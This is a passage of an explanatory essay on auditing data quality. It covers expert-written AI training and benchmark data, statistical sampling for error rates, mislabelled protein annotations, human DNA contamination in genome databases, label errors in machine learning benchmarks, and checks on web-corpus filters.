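
As models improved, ordinary contractors could correct fewer of the models' mistakes, so developers turned to specialists. By 2025, companies such as Surge AI and Mercor were recruiting doctors, lawyers and scientists to write and grade examples for AI developers. The largest developers seldom publish these collections, so outsiders can't measure their coverage as Rembeza and Engqvist did for enzymes.

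Experts increasingly write grading criteria as well as answers. In 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a test for which 262 physicians helped write nearly 49,000 criteria for judging answers in 5,000 health conversations. Developers can use similar criteria to score answers during training. This resembles a UniProt rule, because an expert specifies what a good answer must contain and a program checks any number of answers against it. It also has a similar weakness, since a model usually does the checking and may make mistakes.

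HealthBench also suggests that expert-written answers are losing their advantage on ordinary questions. Physicians who could see answers from OpenAI's late-2024 models wrote better ones, but they no longer improved on answers from the April 2025 models. GPT-4.1 judged the answers using the physicians' criteria. Experts may therefore add more by finding and correcting the remaining failures than by writing thousands of typical answers.

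Collecting only the questions that models get wrong raises the share of wrong answers in a trusted set. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions and give the wrong answer to 30 of them, and a model answers 90% of the questions correctly. If the developers keep only the questions on which the model and the experts disagree, they keep about 97 that the model got wrong and nearly all 30 that the experts got wrong. The error rate of the trusted set rises from 3% to about 24%.

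Selecting for hard questions seems to have also selected for wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 test whose organisers kept only questions that leading models had failed. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated that 29% of the test's chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published evidence, and a later review by the organisers put the figure at about 18%. Hard cases need more checking than easy ones, preferably by a second expert who hasn't seen the first one's answer.

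Data labelled as human-written may have been written by a model. In 2023, researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, estimated that 33% to 46% of crowd workers on a summarising task had used a language model. Specialists may do the same, and a developer who trains on their answers could then copy another model's mistakes while treating them as expert data.

Developers also have to notice a failure before they can send it to an expert. They usually look for questions on which a model is unsure, gives inconsistent answers or fails a test. If a model confidently repeats a common error, and the model that checks it accepts the answer, the question is unlikely to reach an expert who could correct it.

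## Audit samples and full scans

A random audit can catch errors that nobody suspects, but how much it reveals depends on how large the sample is and how the auditor draws it.

### How much a sample can reveal

If 1% of the records in a database were wrong, a random sample of 300 would have about a 5% chance of containing no errors, because 0.99 to the power 300 is 0.049. An auditor who finds no errors in 300 random records can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. In general, if *n* random records contain no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*. This limit hardly depends on the size of the database, so a sample of 300 gives about the same limit for 200 million proteins as for 200,000.

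A low overall error rate can hide a very high error rate in a small group of records. Suppose one protein family makes up 0.1% of the database and 90% of its labels are wrong. Those errors add only 0.09 percentage points to the overall error rate. A sample of 1,000 records contains about one member of the family on average, and has a 37% chance of containing none. A biologist who works on that family would learn almost nothing about its labels from the audit.

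Sampling by group works much better here. Suppose the database has 100 families of very different sizes, and the auditor checks three records from each instead of 300 at random. The chance of including at least one wrong record from the bad family is then 99.9%, compared with only 24% for the random sample.

The auditor then has to weight each family's result by the family's size. If the other 99 families had no errors, the bad one would supply about three wrong records out of 300, and the unweighted error rate would be almost 1%, ten times the true figure. Checking three records per family also detects only families with very high error rates. A family with 5% wrong labels would pass the check 86% of the time, and it takes 59 correct records in a row to show with 95% confidence that a family's error rate is below 5%.

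The way the auditor groups proteins also affects which errors the audit finds. Grouping by sequence would expose a family of fuconate dehydratases that all have the wrong name. Grouping by label would work better for the proteins that DeepECTransformer wrongly labeled histidine kinases, because they belonged to unrelated families.

### Estimating errors by adding more

Checking even a few hundred protein labels by experiment is expensive, so Jones and colleagues instead corrupted known shares of the curated Gene Ontology labels and measured how far the agreement between similar proteins fell. They used 59,251 proteins and corrupted 2% to 40% of the labels in steps of two percentage points, repeating each step 100 times. Agreement fell in almost a straight line, so they could extend the line back to the agreement expected of a database without errors.

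Nobody knows how well error-free labels would agree, because similar proteins can have different functions. Jones and colleagues estimated this in two ways. They first assumed that any two proteins with one label in common would agree completely if there were no errors. They then assumed that the labels from UniProt's curators had no errors and measured how well those agreed. The two estimates were 88% and 85%. The estimated error rate was 13% to 18% for curated labels that did not rely on sequence similarity, 49% for those that did, and 28% to 30% for all curated labels together.

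These estimates are probably somewhat too high because some of the artificial errors landed on labels that were already wrong, where they could do no further harm. Agreement therefore fell more slowly than it would have in a clean database, which makes the existing errors look more numerous. If the existing errors were as scattered as the artificial ones, correcting for this overlap would lower the 49% estimate to roughly a third, and the 13% to 18% range to about 12% to 15%.

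Copied errors have the opposite effect. If two similar proteins have the same wrong label, the labels match and the method treats them as correct. The artificial errors were random, so the experiment could not measure how many copied errors the method missed.

### Waiting for later experiments

Škunca and colleagues used experiments that other biologists had done anyway. They compared releases of UniProt's Gene Ontology labels three years apart, between 2006 and 2011, for 12 well-studied organisms. A new experiment might confirm an old electronic label or contradict it, or UniProt might have removed the label in the meantime. The group defined a label's reliability as

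confirmed / (confirmed + contradicted + removed)

and ignored labels to which nothing had happened.

For the 2008 release, the electronic labels had an average reliability of 0.52. Labels that curators had assigned without direct experimental evidence scored 0.33, mainly because UniProt had removed many mouse labels after doubts arose about the papers behind them. Excluding all labels with the same evidence code as the removed ones raised the curators' score to 0.58, slightly above that of the electronic labels.

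This result is more favourable to automatic labelling than the earlier study. Jones and colleagues had followed the usual view and listed electronic labels among the most error-prone kinds, without testing them. In the later study, electronic labels became more reliable as their number grew, and the best ones came from specialised sources, such as EC numbers. Many of the programs relied on keywords and family descriptions that curators had written, so the curators share credit for the result.

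Reliability is more useful for comparing sources of labels, or one year with another, than as an error rate. A reliability of 0.52 doesn't mean that 48% of the labels were wrong. UniProt may remove a label because its policy has become more cautious, as had recently happened with labels from HAMAP rules. *Understanding how and why the Gene Ontology and its annotations evolve*, a guide to such changes, warns that a changed label was not necessarily incorrect. Some false labels also go undetected, because biologists seldom record experimental evidence that a protein lacks a function.

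### What happened to the errors

An estimated error rate doesn't identify the wrong records outside the sample, and even a list of wrong records may not get them corrected. Schnoes and colleagues had a list of 1,112 sequences in the NR database that had failed their tests. They rechecked a random 111 of these, and 96% still had the same label. Three had corrected labels, and one no longer had a functional label. Because the sample was small, the share of changed labels among all 1,112 could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%.

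This recheck came before the group published its findings, so it measures how quickly errors disappeared without prompting. The misspelling "Putaitve" is a better test of the response to an audit because biologists had reported it. It remained in most of the affected records for years afterward.

The audits mainly changed the way careful users treat the labels. Jones and colleagues recommended that programs avoid copying from similarity-based labels, and some curators were already avoiding this. Škunca and colleagues asked for separate evidence codes for different kinds of program, but electronic labels still share one code, IEA. Measuring these errors seems to have led to few direct corrections, except where a database's owners could change a rule and recompute the labels.

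### Foreign DNA in genomes

Biologists have done much better with contamination, in which a genome record contains DNA from another species. A sequencing machine reads short fragments, and software joins overlapping ones into longer pieces called contigs. If a technician's DNA gets into a sample of bacteria, some human fragments may form small contigs of their own and enter the database as part of the bacterial genome. An annotation program may then mistake them for genes and add false bacterial proteins to protein databases.

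Early surveys reported very different rates of human contamination in genome databases. *Abundant Human DNA Contamination Identified in Non-Primate Genome Databases* (Longo, O'Neill and O'Neill, 2011) reported human sequence in 492 of 2,749 collections of non-primate DNA. *Human Contamination in Public Genome Assemblies* (Kryukov and Imanishi, 2016) reported it with high confidence in only 154 of 45,735 genomes. The first survey counted whole collections and searched for one very common human repeat, while the second applied a stricter test to individual genomes.

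Later, larger scans cover contamination in far more detail, starting with *Human contamination in bacterial genomes has created thousands of spurious proteins* (Breitwieser, Pertea and colleagues, 2019). *Terminating contamination* (Steinegger and Salzberg, 2020) compares all the sequences in GenBank with one another, and *Rapid and sensitive detection of genome contamination at scale with FCS-GX* (Astashyn, Tvedte and colleagues, 2024) describes the screening tool that NCBI now uses.

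| Scan | Contamination found | Known removals |
|---|---|---|
| Breitwieser and colleagues | Human DNA in 2,250 microbial genomes in RefSeq; 3,437 false protein entries | About 100 of the protein entries, by the time of publication |
| Steinegger and Salzberg | 2,161,746 sequences in GenBank and 114,035 in RefSeq | All 6,698 contaminated pieces of the turkey genome |
| Astashyn and colleagues | 23.4 million sequences in GenBank | 79,593 sequences from 124 RefSeq genomes, and 1,284 whole microbial genomes from RefSeq |

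Each scan was more sensitive or covered more species than the one before, so the rising counts don't mean that contamination grew at the same rate. Astashyn and colleagues found that contamination had made up a steady share of GenBank since 2017 and was 0.16% of its DNA letters in 2023.

Breitwieser and colleagues also explain how the human DNA got past earlier filters. Laboratories usually remove human DNA by comparing their fragments with the reference human genome. But that reference contained too few copies of some repeats that occur thousands of times in human DNA, so the filters missed variants that matched it poorly.

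The false proteins could look convincing because the same human repeat had contaminated genome data from many unrelated bacteria. Nearly identical "proteins" therefore appeared in species that had been evolving apart for a very long time, and biologists normally take such similarity as a sign that a protein does something important. Another 183 false proteins, mostly in the bacterium *Chlamydia psittaci*, were named "Nef attachable domain protein" after a supposed human protein. NCBI later withdrew the human gene entry because the gene did not appear to code for a protein, but the human protein record and the bacterial copies stayed in the databases.

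### Why programs can find this error

A program can detect contamination by comparing sequences, without any experiment. Steinegger and Salzberg searched for stretches of at least 100 letters that were at least 90% identical in organisms from different kingdoms, such as a plant and a bacterium. Genuine matches like these are very rare. If one stretch was on a short contig and the other on a long one, their program treated the short contig as the contaminant. It processed all of GenBank in 12 days on a single computer.

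The original data can often confirm that a flagged sequence is contamination. The program found about 4,000 letters of *E. coli* DNA in the reference genome of a roundworm, *C. elegans*. Steinegger and Salzberg checked raw sequencing data for the same strain and found almost no fragments that matched that region, though about 100 fragments covered each position in the rest of the chromosome. A newer version of the genome lacked the region.

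Only knowledge from outside the record can show that a functional label such as "mandelate racemase" doesn't belong with the sequence.

*Gene Unprediction with Spurio* (2018) covers another error that leaves a trace in the sequence, which is that software sometimes predicts a protein from DNA that no cell translates. The matching DNA in related species then tends to contain many stop signals, which would cut a real protein short. By this test, 0.82% of 100,000 random bacterial entries in TrEMBL were probably not real proteins. An older screen, which depended on families that curators had compiled by hand, caught only 12 of the 100,000.

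Even these scans miss errors and raise false alarms. *ContScout*, a tool published in 2024, found more than 50,000 contaminating proteins in 844 genomes of animals, plants and other eukaryotes. The 2020 program found between 327 and 14,148 in the same set, depending on its settings. It had also flagged 22,013 sequences in a mouse genome because they matched other sequences that were contaminated, including a plant sequence containing mouse DNA. For this reason, Astashyn and colleagues repeatedly screened their own reference collection and removed the contaminants.

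### From scan to cleanup

NCBI could act on its scan of RefSeq because it owns those records. It replaced some contaminated genomes with better versions, removed others, and asked submitters to approve the suppression of foreign sequences. Contamination in RefSeq fell from its 2020 peak by 90% for eukaryotes and by 53% for bacteria and archaea. Cleaning GenBank records requires the submitters' consent, and NCBI cleaned 100 genomes there and attached a warning to 409 others.

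The contamination was also concentrated, with half of it coming from 161 of the nearly 1.6 million genomes in GenBank. A random sample of 1,000 genomes would have had about a 10% chance of including any of those 161.

NCBI began phasing in the new screen for submissions in May 2023, and its *Submission Portal* recommends that laboratories run the tool themselves before they submit a genome. Checking at submission avoids the problem of consent, because the submitter is still working on the record, and it catches contamination before anyone copies it. New sequencing technology needs new checks, however. Martino, Kandathil and Clipman (2026), in *Systematic detection of Oxford Nanopore adapter and barcode contamination in GenBank*, searched for synthetic DNA tags that laboratories attach to samples for a newer sequencing method and sometimes fail to trim off.

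### Wrong answers in benchmarks

Machine learning researchers have audited benchmarks more than training data, probably because benchmarks are smaller and have an official answer for each item. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten well-known test sets and had people check them. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong across the ten sets. Correcting these errors did not change how the models ranked on those benchmarks.

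Error rates in some other benchmarks are much higher. RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, which researchers use to train and test programs that sort documents. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed every page and found that about 10.5% had the wrong label, ranging from 1.5% of résumés to 31.3% of letters. The original release never defined its categories, so Larson and Leach had to write the definitions first. Some of these errors may therefore exist because the first labellers understood a category differently.

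The best reported model matches 98.8% of the labels in the test set. If 10.5% of those labels are wrong, the model must reproduce about nine-tenths of the wrong ones. It has evidently learned these errors as part of the task, as expected when errors are systematic. Near-duplicates may contribute, since 35.2% of the test pages have one in the training set. After Larson and Leach repaired the labels and the other defects they had found, the 13 models they retrained were 0.9 to 2.9 points more accurate.

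Many auditors save work by checking only the items that models get wrong. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic language model, looked at benchmark items that at least one of several strong models had missed, and removed 3,634 of 69,168 items (5.3%). Removal rates for individual benchmarks ranged from 0.6% to 18.2%. This method can't find a wrong official answer that all the models also give. Such errors may become more common as models are trained on more of the same material.

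The shortcut also gives a biased error rate if someone builds a benchmark from the failures. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult images, and estimated from human labels that 41% of its answers were wrong. When models acted as judges, the estimate ranged from 42% to 87% after correction for their error rates on other image sets, and was 48% after correction for their error rates against human labels. An auditor who uses a model as the judge therefore needs human labels for some of the collection under audit.

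The same caution applies to a clinical benchmark whose official answers came partly from GPT-4. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), five copies of an auditing program flagged 279 of 1,047 answers (26.6%) as likely errors. For one of these answers, GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin and extracted a physiologically impossible value. Running five copies of the program doesn't remove the mistakes that all five make. If the program caught 90% of wrong answers and wrongly flagged 10% of correct ones, the true error rate would be about 21%.

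*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that wrong answers in GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, which contains harder academic questions, reappear unchanged in benchmarks built from them. Sometimes one error spreads to many generated variants. Automatic checks can miss such errors if the checks and the answers share a source. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) identifies cases in which the procedures that produced and verified the official answer contained the same mistake.

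### Audits of training corpora

Training corpora are too large for anyone to read in full, and the samples people read are often tiny. A native speaker judged 20 random documents from *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a collection of Somali web text, and found all of them suitable. By the arithmetic above, this rules out only error rates over about 14%.

*Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026) used a language model to decide where to look for problems in the 26.5 million Slovak documents of FineWeb2, a multilingual relative of FineWeb. The model could run searches, count documents by website and read up to 300 documents. It then had to describe each problem as a rule that a simple program could apply to the whole corpus. A native speaker judged a sample of the documents each rule selected, mixed with random documents, without knowing which were which.

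The largest problem was a content farm, a network of sites filled with machine-generated pages. It accounted for 1,408,437 documents, or 5.32% of the corpus, and 12.3% of its words. All of these pages had passed FineWeb2's filters. They were rare before 2022 but made up 38.7% of the documents from one crawl in 2023. The native speaker judged 74% of a sample from the farm to be defective, compared with 8% of the random documents. Six of the model's seven findings held up, but most of the pages matching the seventh were good.

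A simple random sample would also have found the farm, since 300 documents would contain about 16 of its pages. A model that read such a sample did propose the same rule. Czech text with a Slovak label is harder to find that way because it made up only 0.12% of the corpus, so 300 random documents had a 30% chance of including any. But a sample of documents on which the language filter had low confidence also revealed it. The best of these simple strategies confirmed more rules than any run of the exploring model, at less than half the cost. The exploring model's advantage was that it also measured how common each problem was and explained why the filters had missed it.

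The finished rules scan the whole corpus in 0.7 seconds, and anyone can run them on the next crawl. They work for a similar reason to NCBI's screen. A farm's web address identifies it as clearly as a human repeat identifies contamination in a bacterial genome, but false statements on an ordinary page have no such marker.

### Who checks the rejected documents

The Slovak audit covered only documents that the filters had kept. Audits usually do this, so they miss the good documents that filters reject. Suppose a filter keeps 10% of its pool, and an auditor finds that 2% of the rejected documents were good. Those documents are 1.8% of the whole pool, so even if every document the filter kept was good, it has thrown away about 15% of the good ones. An auditor who found no good documents among 300 rejected ones still could not rule out a loss of about 8%.

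Some developers do examine what their filters catch. FineWeb's developers trained a model on pages that their duplicate filter had removed. *SHELF* (2026), a synthetic collection for testing library catalogue software, rejected documents that stated their own catalogue labels. The first version of this check flagged 15% to 20% of the documents. Its developers examined the flags and found that most were false, because the labels were ordinary phrases common in normal text. They narrowed the check, and it then flagged 2.48% of the same corpus.

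More often, developers publish counts. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a report on a small language model, gives the main reasons for rejecting documents and states that the filters kept 2,961,947 of 9,653,444 records. The developers did not train a comparison model without the filters, so they say they can't credit any filter with an improvement.

People sometimes score documents by hand to test a filter before using it. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) describes test sets of up to 511 documents in each of 35 languages. Such a set can reveal good documents that a filter would reject, but only if it includes documents of that kind. These sets contained translations, so they may be a poor test of how a filter scores pages that speakers of those languages write themselves, such as forum posts in dialect.

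Outside researchers can study a filter only if they can obtain or rebuild it. For *Data Caricatures*, the study of African American Language in training data, researchers had to recreate two filters from published descriptions. The original version of one was trained on a collection of books that was no longer available, so they used books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, instead. Their results for that filter come from a close imitation, which may reject somewhat different pages than the original.

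None of these checks is routine, and nobody has ongoing responsibility for rejected web pages the way Swiss-Prot's curators do for their entries. Some developers also make later checks much harder. A filter for the Salamandra language models excluded every web document with a quality score below 0.8, and the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) states that the developers did not keep the raw data. Auditing those rejections would require collecting the pages again and rerunning the filter.
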